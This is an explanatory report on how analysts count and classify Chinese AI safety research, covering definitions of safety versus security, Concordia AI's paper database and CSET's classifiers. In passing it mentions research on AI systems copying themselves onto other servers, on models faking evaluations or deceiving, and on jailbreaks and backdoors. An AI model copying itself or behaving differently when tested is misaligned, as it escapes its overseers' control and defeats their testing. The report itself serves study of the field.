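# How Analysts Count and Classify Chinese AI Safety Research

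## What it takes to count a country's AI safety research

AI safety research is work on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues a goal its makers didn't intend. Several groups in China and the United States have tried to measure how much of this research China produces. They do this through mappings, which are systematic attempts to list, count and classify research, or some other safety output, by stated rules. Their totals range from a handful of papers a month to dozens, and much of the variation comes from differences in those rules.

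Analysts count China's AI safety research because they disagree about whether there is much of it. *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, sets out two rival claims: that China is intrinsically less concerned about AI risk, and that it has recently embraced AI safety. The first claim influences American policy. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, disputes the argument that the United States can neglect safety because China does. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who visited China in July 2026, calls this argument the "but China" endpoint of policy arguments in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*.

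If an American official knows of very few Chinese safety papers, there may be few, or there may be many that outsiders don't see. The second possibility was roughly why Concordia AI, then called Concordia Consulting, wrote its first report in October 2023. International understanding of Chinese thinking on AI "remains limited", it wrote in a summary that the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China* reproduces. Research on Chinese science in general offers some support. The Economist's *Too much Chinese science is ignored by the West* describes a working paper by Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao, which found that only about a third of the citations of Chinese papers between 1980 and 2022 came from outside the country, against around half for America and the European Union. But this is weak evidence, because the study did not single out AI safety, and Chinese researchers may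 cite their colleagues excessively, which would lower the foreign share.

Counting papers can settle only part of this dispute. A list of real papers refutes the claim that China does no safety research. A short list proves much less, because it could result from either a small field or a poor search. Paper counts also don't measure concern about AI risks. According to ChinaTalk, the main bottleneck in China is money, so people who care about the risks may still publish nothing.

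Four kinds of organisation track Chinese AI safety work. Concordia AI keeps a hand-picked database of papers. Its staff member Kwan Yee Ng describes it in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University counts papers by machine, and its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) turns the data into public tools. Policy institutes study organisations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), for example, examined the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. Research firms audit company disclosures. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese developers and found published safety results for 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6%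 of model releases*.

### The six steps

Whatever the unit, paper or institution or model release, anyone who makes such a count has to do six things:

1. define safety;
2. choose a corpus, the full set of documents from which to draw;
3. select the items in it that fit the definition;
4. assign them to a country;
5. sort them by topic;
6. compare the result with some other figure.

The definition affects the count most, and the next part of this section discusses it. The corpus also limits the count, because analysts can't count work outside it, however careful they are later. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covers only articles with English titles or abstracts, so it leaves out articles that exist only in Chinese, in databases such as CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure). SemiAnalysis drew on published material, so its 3.6% is a rate of publication, and companies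 could have run tests without publishing the results.

Analysts can select papers by hand, as Concordia AI's staff do, or with a classifier, as ETO does. A classifier is a program that determines from a paper's text whether the paper belongs to a field. Both methods produce errors, and there are standard ways to report how many.

The country a paper is assigned to can depend on whether analysts go by who owns the research group or where its researchers work. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) lists 11 key Chinese research groups, including Microsoft Research Asia, which a stricter rule about ownership would exclude because Microsoft is American. The list also includes a team at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, whose safety work was done by researchers based in the United States. Concordia AI left ByteDance off its chart of where the groups are for that reason,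 and a stricter rule about location would remove it from the list too.

The rules for which papers to include affect each topic's share of the total. Concordia AI found in 2024 that interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, made up a much smaller share of Chinese papers than other directions did. It said this was partly because much interpretability work uses small models, while the database includes only papers on large models or on AI models for scientific research. The small share therefore doesn't show that Chinese researchers are indifferent to interpretability.

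Comparing countries requires figures produced by the same rules, and often these don't exist. SemiAnalysis did not provide comparable figures for American developers, so its percentage alone cannot show that Chinese companies disclose less. ETO does have comparable figures. Its analysts estimated that safety made up 2% of all AI research, and that Chinese authors were less prevalent in safety research than in AI research overall. Both estimates cover only articles with English titles or abstracts.

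### What 安全 takes in

The Chinese term for AI safety is 人工智能安全. Most of the difficulty comes from its last two characters, 安全 (*anquan*), which can mean safety or security depending on the context, as Matt Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. The word can therefore cover extreme risks, the cybersecurity of models, and "content security", the control of politically sensitive material. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear from the context. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* uses the same term for the assessments of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

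Concordia AI's 2024 report distinguishes safety from security. It defines safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and security as protection of the systems themselves from attack and compromise. The report covers only safety, so it leaves out the cybersecurity of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), data security and the physical security of AI facilities. It also covers only frontier AI, which Concordia AI defines as the most capable general-purpose models and narrow models in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. A broader definition would include any harm that an AI system causes or suffers.

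Four kinds of document show where the two definitions part.

Concordia AI counts jailbreak papers, which describe ways of getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, as safety research. It places them under robustness, reasoning that some topics belong to both safety and security. Its 2024 examples include a Tsinghua University group's method for attacking systems of several cooperating AI agents. A strict distinction between safety and security would exclude these papers, because a jailbreak is an attack on a system. Including them is sensible, since a jailbroken model can go on to harm other people.

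A content-moderation benchmark, a set of test questions that checks whether a chatbot avoids forbidden material, is plainly about *anquan* to a Chinese regulator, but it falls outside the narrow English sense of "safety". China's first AI regulations required providers to carry out "safety/security evaluations" of their algorithms. Sheehan writes that the purpose was to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' economic or social rights. Concordia AI treats content security as separate from frontier safety. Yet its 2024 report lists FLAMES, a benchmark from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, under evaluations of value alignment, and FLAMES tests ordinary harmlessness along with Chinese values such as harmony. A single benchmark can therefore contain material from both sides of the boundary, and an analyst has to count all of it or none of it.

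A data-security standard is easier to classify, because Concordia AI's definition excludes it by name. Chinese institutions, however, often group data security with work that Western researchers would recognise as AI safety. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the 2026 priorities of TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, include agent safety and AI safety guardrails as well as AI data security and personal information protection. Anyone who counts the committee's *anquan* standards without reading them will therefore include both safety and data-security standards.

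The remaining case is research on power-seeking, the tendency of a language model to acquire resources or influence beyond what its task requires. Researchers at Tianjin University included tests for it in a benchmark called OpenEval. This work is central to the narrow definition and also fits the broad one. Only someone who used *anquan* in the regulators' older sense of content control would exclude it, so the word's meanings can't be ordered from narrowest to widest with each including the one before.

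The English term is hardly more settled. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* says Western safety debates emphasise existential risk from superintelligence, which is narrower than Concordia AI's scope. ETO uses the term far more broadly. The prominent clusters of safety research its analysts picked out include algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning (corrupting a model through its training data). CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety/security governance is similarly broad. Partway through the report, its translator had found results from CAICT's safety benchmark only for hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* gives a hallucination rate above 10% for all fifteen models.

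The effect on a total is easy to see in two published figures. ETO estimated that about 30,000 safety-related articles appeared worldwide between 2017 and 2022, and that 12% had Chinese authors. That is about 3,600 articles, or 50 a month. Concordia AI counted an average of six a month over seven months of 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the following half-year. The gap arises because the two organisations were counting different things, not because Chinese safety research collapsed at the end of 2022. Besides defining safety research differently, ETO included any article with a Chinese author in its 12%, while Concordia AI requires a substantial Chinese contribution. According to Labenz, Concordia AI's database was growing by 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026, but the similarity to ETO's earlier average is a coincidence.

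### An invented example

The ten documents below are made up. The narrow column uses a definition like Concordia AI's, and the broad column counts documents about any harm caused by or done to an AI system.

| No. | Invented document | Authors work in | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A way to jailbreak a large language model | China | yes | yes |
| 2 | A study of power-seeking in language models | China, US | yes | yes |
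| 3 | A test of whether large models help with chemical weapons | China | yes | yes |
| 4 | A method for making a large model forget dangerous knowledge | China, US | yes | yes |
| 5 | A content-moderation benchmark for chatbots | China | no | yes |
| 6 | A study of gender bias in a small recruitment model | China | no | yes |
| 7 | A measurement of hallucination in chatbots | China | no | yes |
| 8 | A data-security standard for AI training | China | no | yes |
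| 9 | A technique for protecting model weights from theft | China | no | yes |
| 10 | A faster image-recognition model | China | no | no |

The narrow total is four and the broad total is nine, and neither is a mistake. If the corpus includes only research papers, it excludes the standard before anyone applies a definition, and the broad total falls to eight.

A keyword search over all ten documents might return numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. Precision is the share of the returned documents that qualify, and recall is the share of all qualifying documents that the search returned. Under the narrow definition, three of the six results qualify, so precision is 50%, and the search found three of the four qualifying documents, so recall is 75%. Under the broad definition, all six results qualify, so precision is 100%, and the search found six of the nine qualifying documents, so recall is 67%.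 Because the same search can have a precision of 50% or 100%, a precision figure means little unless the reader knows which definition the checkers used to mark the results.

Analysts can also use precision and recall to correct a count. The true total equals the number selected, multiplied by precision and divided by recall, so 6 × 0.50 ÷ 0.75 gives four and 6 × 1.00 ÷ 0.67 gives nine. A total can be right even if the list is bad, since a search with precision and recall both at 50% returns the correct number of documents, but half of them are the wrong ones. Precision is much easier to estimate than recall, because analysts can read a sample of what the search returned, whereas recall depends on documents the search missed.

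Analysts must also choose how to credit work with authors in more than one country. Two of the four narrow documents have authors in both China and the United States, and the other two have authors only in China. Full counting gives each country on a document one whole credit, so China scores four and the United States two, a total of six credits for four documents. Fractional counting divides one credit per document among the countries, here equally, so China scores three and the United States one. China's lead is therefore two to one under full counting and three to one under fractional counting.

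ETO's shares appear to be full counts, since its analysts report the percentages of articles that "had" American authors (40%) and Chinese authors (12%). An article written jointly in Beijing and Boston would count toward both figures, so they can't be added to get the two countries' combined share. Subtracting the Chinese figure from 100% also doesn't give the full share of research involving other countries, because articles in the 12% can have American, European or other authors too.

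## Concordia AI's hand-picked database of papers

Concordia AI's staff pick the papers themselves, so the totals depend on their judgement as well as their written rules. Knowing who the staff are helps in interpreting those totals.

The organisation studies Chinese AI safety and also takes part in it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Shanghai AI Lab published a risk mitigation strategy with Concordia AI in July 2025, during the World AI Conference, a yearly event in Shanghai backed by the central government. The lab is one of the research groups that Concordia AI counts. Concordia AI also held its own safety forum at the conference, according to its *Special Edition* on the event. The archive of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lists another forum in 2026, with the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, among the speakers. It also lists a platform on which Concordia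 AI tests the safety of frontier models.

Its staff have similar access abroad. Brian Tse sits on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of principles for building and running AI systems safely. Other members include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Kwan Yee Ng contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chaired. People who meet laboratory heads at their own events will probably hear of papers that a keyword search misses, and can ask the authors what a paper is for.

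This position also gives Concordia AI an interest in the result. Tse argues in public that China takes AI safety seriously, and a long list of papers supports that claim. Funding may matter too. ChinaTalk describes a sector short of money, where an organisation would presumably rather show donors a growing field than a stagnant one.

Still, there is little sign that this interest has inflated the list. Concordia AI could have counted more papers by defining safety more broadly. It names the papers it counts, so sceptics can check its choices. It also publishes findings that are awkward for Tse's case. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* cites one such finding, that only five of China's ten leading AI firms reported safety evaluations in the year to May 2026.

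Concordia AI's partnership with Shanghai AI Lab can't account for much of the count. The lab produced roughly one in ten papers in the database, according to ChinaTalk. Even if Concordia AI had favored its partner and none of those papers belonged there, removing them would cut a total of 50 to 60 papers a month to between 45 and 54. A general leniency towards Chinese papers could account for more, and detecting it would require rereading a sample of the list.

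### The rules of 2024

The May 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* gives the criteria for including papers. The database then covered preprints and papers from April 2023 to May 2024, "released with substantial contribution from Chinese authors". They had to be about frontier models, which Concordia AI defined by example, using a diagram that sorts AI systems by generality and potential harm. Among general models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 count as frontier, but the older GPT-3 does not. Among narrow models, those for bioengineering count, but AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not. Concordia AI also excludes lethal autonomous weapons, to keep to non-military risks.

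Some papers will be borderline. For example, a staff member would have to decide whether a study of how someone might misuse protein-design software more closely resembled AlphaFold or models for bioengineering.

Concordia AI says it restricted the list to frontier models to keep it clearly defined and to have high confidence in each entry. Papers on smaller models don't qualify, so leaving them out doesn't lower recall under that definition. Their absence does matter to readers who treat the total as a count of all Chinese safety research, but the list wasn't meant to provide one.

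The condition about Chinese authors is vaguer. The report doesn't say how large a contribution must be to count as substantial, and refers readers to a guide in the database. One of its examples suggests a fairly generous reading. Its survey of Chinese research includes an international team's paper on the risks of using language-model agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks) in scientific work. The only Chinese participant the report mentions is a professor from Shanghai Jiao Tong University's AI Security Lab.

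Concordia AI assigns each paper in the database to one of six research directions, which it adapted from the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher.

| Direction | What it covers | An example from the 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling what AI systems tend to do, and making their actions benefit society | A Fudan University method for getting agents to follow social norms |
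| Robustness | Resilience to outside interference | Backdoor attacks on agents, by Peking University and WeChat AI |
| Systemic safety | Wider risks, including cyberattacks, scientific misuse and fake media | Watermarks for text from language models, by ByteDance |
| Monitoring (evaluations) | Detecting dangerous capabilities as they emerge | SALAD-Bench, a Shanghai AI Lab benchmark with questions on biological and chemical harms |
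| Monitoring (interpretability) | Explaining a model's internal behaviour | A Peking University study that read a model's beliefs from its internal activity |
| Monitoring (other) | Remaining monitoring work, such as trojans and calibration | None |

The directions overlap, which affects how to interpret their shares. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and many researchers use "trojan" for the same thing. Concordia AI puts backdoor attacks under robustness and trojans under the last kind of monitoring, probably because planting a trigger is an attack and finding one is monitoring, but many papers do both. Chemical misuse is also split, with methods for preventing it under systemic safety and tests for it under evaluations.

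A similar problem arises with unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. The 2024 edition puts it under alignment. A paper that removes knowledge of dangerous chemistry could go under systemic safety just as well, and one that uses unlearning to stop jailbreaks could go under robustness. Another team sorting the same papers might well get different proportions. Alignment was the most common direction in 2024, but that may partly reflect Concordia AI's choices about what to put there.

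The six directions come from American work, which makes the list easier to compare with Western research. But they have no heading for topics prominent mainly in China, so a benchmark that tests a model for Chinese values has to go under evaluations, next to tests for power-seeking.

### Anchor authors and key groups

Concordia AI also counts research groups. It calls the last two or three people named on each paper anchor authors, assuming that they guided the research. It then lists a group as a key group if at least one member was an anchor author on at least three frontier safety papers.

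The assumption is reasonable in machine learning, where senior researchers are usually listed last. It works less well when a paper has only three authors, because the last three then include whoever ran the experiments, or when it comes from a very large laboratory, where the last author may be a director who did little more than approve the work.

The threshold favours groups where one person supervises most of the safety work. A laboratory with one professor and three safety papers qualifies, but a department whose ten professors have each supervised two doesn't, even though it has produced twenty. Joint work can increase the number of key groups. If a paper's last three authors come from three laboratories, it counts towards the threshold for each laboratory, so the same trio could create three key groups by writing three papers together. The number of key groups is therefore a count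 of supervisors who return to the subject, grouped by employer, and not a measure of how many Chinese institutions do safety research.

### Some papers put through the rules

Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China wrote a preprint on preventing the misuse of AI in science, particularly in chemistry. The preprint passes every test for inclusion. The frontier rule covers AI models for science, and the researchers worked at institutions in China. *The State of AI Safety in China* also includes misuse for chemical weapons in its scope, even though some people would call that topic security. Concordia AI put the paper under systemic safety, but a different reader could have filed it under evaluations because the researchers had also built a benchmark for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The paper counted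 toward the threshold of three papers for each of its last two or three authors.

*R²AI*, a September 2025 paper about making AI resistant and resilient, shows how the anchor-author rule applies to a director. The Cognitive Revolution mentions it in an overview of recent Chinese work and notes that its last author is Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Lab. Under the rule, Zhou is an anchor author. The paper is clearly about safety, since it opens by citing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal for AI systems with mathematically grounded safety guarantees. The rule can't establish whether Zhou guided the research himself or signed it as head of the institution. This doesn't affect the list here, because the lab qualified in 2024, but it would determine whether a smaller institution with exactly three papers is included.

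The authorship condition separates two pieces of work on almost the same question. *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, from a Chinese group in December 2024, is about AI systems that copy themselves without human help. Labenz describes a similar experiment in which Palisade Research, an American organisation, got a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to hack into another server and set up a copy of itself there. Concordia AI's rules admit the Chinese group's paper and exclude Palisade's work because they go by who did the research, not whose model it was. That is the right choice for measuring what Chinese researchers produce, but it makes the database a poor guide to how much anyone knows about the safety of Chinese models.

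Research can also meet every condition about subject and authorship and still be missing from the database. At an event around the 2026 World AI Conference, Labenz saw a presentation on isolating a large model's dangerous capabilities in particular components, so that its operators could switch them off. His team searched in English and Chinese and found no preprint. Until the researchers post one, a database of preprints and papers can't include the work.

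One entry in the 2024 edition is harder to reconcile with the frontier rule. Under interpretability, the report describes work led by Ma Yi of the University of Hong Kong on a new kind of model designed to be mathematically interpretable. A strict reader would probably leave it out, because it proposes a different architecture rather than studying an existing large model. Concordia AI was, by its own account, short of interpretability papers at the time, and may have relaxed the rule to show that researchers were working on the subject.

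### The series, edition by edition

The first report, of October 2023, listed 13 key groups, and Tse gave copies to other attendees at the British government's AI Safety Summit that year. Later editions describe Chinese research of that period as fairly conventional. Most alignment work aimed to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Evaluations dealt mainly with toxicity, bias and content security.

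In May 2024 the number of key groups fell from 13 to 11. Concordia AI had introduced the threshold of three papers and removed five groups that hadn't published enough relevant work since 2023. It also merged two Tsinghua University groups, because the same professor, Huang Minlie, led the relevant research at both, and added four new groups. According to Concordia AI, more Chinese groups were becoming interested in safety at the time, so anyone who compared the two lists without reading the note about the threshold could have wrongly concluded that the field had shrunk.

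Five of the original 13 groups were removed because they did not meet a standard of three papers in about a year. Either the first list included groups with only a slight connection to frontier safety, or some groups had moved on to other subjects. Both are plausible in such a new field.

The 2024 edition also gave the first of the monthly figures, which add up to roughly 130 papers over 13 months. Most key groups were at universities, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai, with a few in companies and state-backed laboratories.

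*AI Safety in China* (2025), Concordia AI's review of 2024, appeared in early 2025 and extended the data to mid-December 2024. It reported averages of about 7 papers a month in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Alignment and robustness were still the largest directions. Interpretability remained small, but its volume and share grew, with new work on finding the parts of a network responsible for safe behaviour. Other researchers studied how to prevent malicious fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a published model to remove its safeguards. Seventeen papers, or about 8% of the year's output at 18 papers a month, had "agent" in the title.

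The number of key groups rose from 11 in May to 24 in December. Because the number had doubled while monthly output held steady, Concordia AI suggested that more Chinese researchers might be making frontier safety a main focus of their work. The growth of the database could also explain the increase. The threshold is a fixed number of papers, and the database had grown from about 13 months of papers to about 20. If Concordia AI counted everything since April 2023, supervisors could cross the threshold without publishing any faster. For example, a professor who signed last on one safety paper in June 2023, one in January 2024 and one in August 2024 would have had two papers in May, one short of the threshold, and three in December.

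The totals fit this explanation. In May 2024 the database held roughly 130 papers and Concordia AI listed 11 key groups, or about 12 papers per group. By December it held roughly 270 papers and listed 24 key groups, or about 11 papers per group. The number of key groups roughly doubled because the number of papers did. Concordia AI may still be right that researchers were becoming more committed, but the increase in key groups is evidence of that only if the window stayed at one year.

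According to the same review, the number of company laboratories among the key groups grew from two to five. Their share rose only slightly, from 18% to 21%, because most of the new groups were at universities.

Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Ng and Tse wrote the July 2026 edition, which covers the year to June 2026. It came out with a website, aisafetychina.com, where visitors can explore the database by paper and by research group. Labenz read the figure of 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026 on that site. He offers it as "something like" the current rate, which is enough for a rough comparison.

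Labenz also reads out paper titles. They include *Evaluation Faking*, on models that behave differently when tested; *DeceptionBench*, a benchmark for deceptive behaviour; and a pair of papers on attacking and defending the models that control robots. Two papers from March 2026 deal with interpretability, a subject that The Cognitive Revolution describes as rising in China. The titles show that Chinese researchers work on these subjects, but not what share of the database each subject makes up, because Labenz chose them to show how closely Chinese research resembles American research.

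### How fast the count grew

The monthly figures come from three accounts with overlapping periods.

| Period | Papers a month | Account |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | about 6 | 2024 edition |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 | 2024 edition |
| April to December 2023 | about 7 | review of 2024 |
| January to mid-December 2024 | 18 | review of 2024 |
| Mid-2026 | 50 to 60 | Labenz, from the website |

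The overlap between the periods shows roughly when output first rose. Seven papers a month for the nine months to December 2023 makes 63, and 6 a month for the first seven of those months makes 42, which leaves 21 for November and December, or about 10 a month. Nearly 90 papers appeared in the six months from November, so about 69 of them appeared between January and April 2024, or 17 a month. The figures are rounded and the period boundaries are approximate, but the figures are consistent with each other. Output almost tripled around the end of 2023 and then stayed at 17 or 18 papers a month for the rest of 2024.

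Concordia AI noticed the plateau and wrote that interest might have levelled off after rising sharply in the two years after ChatGPT's release. It expected 2025 to keep up the pace, or to exceed it if agents and robots drew more attention. The later figures fit the more optimistic forecast better. Output rose from 18 papers a month in 2024 to between 50 and 60 in mid-2026, an increase of 67% to 83% a year, or a doubling every 14 to 16 months.

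The monthly count grew by a factor of seven to nine over the whole period, from an average of 7 papers in 2023, or about a doubling every year. Labenz gives a figure of "more than 10x", but he starts from "just a couple papers a month" in 2023, and that year's average in Concordia AI's own reports is three times as high. A single month early in 2023 may have been that low, but measuring from the lowest month inflates the growth rate.

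The 2026 figure may also be biased, though less so, because it describes recent months, while the figures for 2023 and 2024 are averages over many months. Researchers tend to post preprints around the deadlines of large conferences, several of which are in the first half of the year. If Labenz was looking at busy months, the average for the year would be lower than 50 to 60.

### Where the growth could have come from

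A sevenfold to ninefold rise in the count could have several causes. Concordia AI may have changed its rules, or more papers may now qualify under the same rules. It may also have become better at finding papers. Any of these changes would make the count exaggerate the growth of safety research. Alternatively, Chinese researchers may have written more about language models in general, with safety research growing at the same pace. That growth would be real, but it would not show that Chinese researchers give safety a higher priority than they used to.

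Concordia AI disclosed the one large change it made to its rules, which was to the threshold for key groups and did not affect the number of papers. Its description of the database also changed slightly, from papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors in 2024 to papers by Chinese institutions in 2025. A paper by a Chinese researcher in California might fit the first description but not the second, though this may be only a change of wording.

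The frontier rule can raise the count even if its wording stays the same, because more papers clear a fixed line each year as models improve. In 2023, a student with one graphics card might have studied a model weaker than GPT-3.5, and Concordia AI would have excluded the paper. By 2026, the same student could download a far better model for free, and a paper on the same subject would qualify. If half of all Chinese papers on frontier safety topics used models above the line in 2023 and nine in ten did in 2026, the count would have risen by a factor of 1.8 without any additional research. The growing share of interpretability papers in 2024 could reflect this effect, since the rule had excluded many of them for using small models, or it could reflect more people taking up interpretability. If Concordia AI raises the line as models improve, the bias disappears or even reverses.

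Better searching may explain part of the rise, but it can't explain all of it. Concordia AI's staff know more groups than they did in 2023, and each key group gives them more authors to follow. But if better searching were the whole explanation, Chinese researchers would already have been writing about 55 qualifying papers a month in 2023, and Concordia AI would have found only 7 of them, or 13%. Its staff are in Beijing and specialise in the subject, so they are unlikely to have missed that many.

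The overlapping figures offer a partial check on whether better searching raised the totals. When searchers improve and go back over earlier months, the old totals rise. If November and December 2023 had each produced 15 papers, as the 2024 edition's average for that half-year might suggest, the nine months to December would have averaged 8 a month. The average in the later review is about 7, so there is no sign that Concordia AI found many overlooked papers from 2023 when it updated the database. This evidence is limited because it is unclear whether the staff looked for them. People who keep a running list often add new papers without rechecking old months, in which case better searching raises only the recent totals.

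The growth of language-model research is the hardest of the three to deal with, because Concordia AI's monthly figures count safety papers but not the other papers on large models that Chinese researchers wrote in the same month. The database begins in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when research on such models was only starting to expand, so almost any related topic would show steep growth from that date. The papers on agents and robots suggest that safety researchers also follow the wider field when choosing subjects.

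A pause in Chinese model launches may also have contributed to the low start. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Chinese companies with models like ChatGPT could not launch them for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote the standards. Researchers had fewer Chinese models to study during that time, and output rose soon after. The effect was probably modest, since Chinese groups were willing to work on foreign models. One Tsinghua team, for example, tested Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V.

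A hypothetical calculation shows how much of the increase the three causes could explain together. Suppose the figure for 2026 is 55 papers a month, which is 7.9 times the average for 2023. Suppose also that the frontier rule accounts for a factor of 1.8, as above, and that a rise in recall from 60% to 90% accounts for a factor of 1.5. That leaves a factor of 2.9. If Chinese research on large models also grew by a factor of 2.9 over the same period, safety's share of it didn't change. None of these inputs is a measurement, and the true ones could be much smaller, but none is outlandish and all are consistent with the published count. Even on these assumptions, Chinese researchers were producing almost three times as many frontier safety papers a month in 2026 as in 2023.

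Separating the causes would require the same people to search afresh for papers from one month in 2023 and one in 2026, using the same sources and the same cutoff for frontier models. They could also count all papers on large models in each month, which would give the total needed to calculate the share about safety.

Concordia AI has published this kind of figure for conferences. It counted 10 forums on AI safety and governance out of 133 at the World AI Conference in 2023, and 15 out of 107 in 2024. The share rose from 7.5% to 14% while the total number of forums fell, so general growth can't explain the increase. One of the 2024 forums was Concordia AI's own. If it was among the 15, excluding it gives 14 out of 106, or 13%. At the Zhongguancun Forum, a large technology conference in Beijing, no AI forums were devoted to safety or governance in either year.

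## Machine-classified counts from Georgetown's CSET

CSET's analysts read a sample of papers and use software to classify the rest. They can apply the same rule to papers from every country, which isn't possible with a hand-picked list of Chinese papers, but nobody has read most of the papers in their totals. In 2022, two of the analysts looked for groups of related papers and counted every paper in each group. Since 2023, CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has labelled each article individually.

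### Clusters of papers that cite one another

CSET's Map of Science groups research papers into clusters based on how they cite one another. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched it for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Robustness research deals with systems that generally work well but fail in unusual or hostile conditions, and it includes work on data poisoning. In reward learning, a system infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback instead of following a goal its designers wrote down.

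The search had four steps:

1. They took keywords from overviews of the field, such as "adversarial example", "human feedback" and "corrigibility". They left out "distributional shift", although it is a real safety problem, because researchers use the phrase throughout machine learning.
2. They kept clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. There were 42.
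3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from each cluster and dropped clusters on other subjects, such as spelling correction. That left 13.
4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster, and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. That left eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant, by cluster |
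|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79% to 96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79% to 86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62% to 81% |

The last column shows estimated precision, plus or minus ten percentage points. Applying these estimates to each cluster implies that about 12,700 of the 15,197 papers, or 84%, were relevant. The brief's appendix has lower figures for two of the reward-learning clusters (56% instead of 81%, and 59% instead of 62%), but they only reduce the total to about 12,400.

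Recall is harder to judge. The last step dropped five clusters that held only about 530 relevant papers, by the analysts' estimates. The earlier steps probably lost more, because safety papers in clusters mainly about other subjects never reached the sample. The rule that half the papers must be about AI also excluded a cluster on the future of AI. That cluster contained *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned general worries about AI into technical problems, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Toner and Acharya noticed this and described the cluster in an appendix, but the count still left out some of the best-known writing on AI safety.

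The United States led in all three areas. Chinese output grew rapidly in robustness between 2018 and 2020, lagged well behind in interpretability, and came third in reward learning, after the United States and the European Union. But most of the robustness work was on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail, such as a stop sign with stickers that a model reads as a speed limit. Concordia AI's database, which covers only frontier models, would exclude nearly all of this work.

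Toner and Acharya also ran some searches with Chinese translations of their keywords and found no further clusters. They concluded that Chinese researchers either published on these topics in English or cited enough English-language work to appear in the same clusters.

Nobody can update these results by looking up the same clusters, because CSET rebuilt the map before the brief came out. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO)'s *Documentation* for the Map of Science, the map now has nearly 92,000 clusters, based on citations and text similarity. A search for AI safety returns every cluster in which at least 10% of recent articles carry ETO's safety label, which replaces the keywords and hand screening used in 2022.

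### How the Almanac labels an article

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO)'s Research Almanac is a website with figures on research by topic, country and organisation. Its articles come from CSET's Merged Academic Corpus, which contains over 280 million articles from five sources, including arXiv and the open database OpenAlex, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus. Software merges duplicates, so a preprint and its published version should count once. Articles with English titles or abstracts then go through two classifiers.

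The first classifier picks out articles about AI. CSET trained it on arXiv papers, which already have subject tags from their authors and editors. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) reported a precision of 89% and a recall of 87% on other arXiv papers, and a recall of 81% on papers from leading AI conferences. The second classifier runs only on articles that pass the first, so any safety paper the first one misses is left out of the count.

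To build the second classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the articles using the same written definition, and the two sets of judgements agreed 75% of the time.

ETO had only 2,806 examples for training a classifier, so it used a technique called weak supervision. Its staff wrote or adopted 83 simple rules, each a rough test of whether an article is about safety. Most look for particular words, venues or publication dates, and 14 depend on which group of similar articles an article belongs to. Software combined the results into provisional labels, including labels for 15,000 AI articles that nobody had marked, and ETO trained the final model on these labels.

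The final model had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. About 27 of every 100 articles it selected were not about safety by ETO's definition, and it missed about 20 of every 100 articles that were. CSET's classifiers for other subjects are more precise. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) reports precision of 80% for cybersecurity and 86% for chip design.

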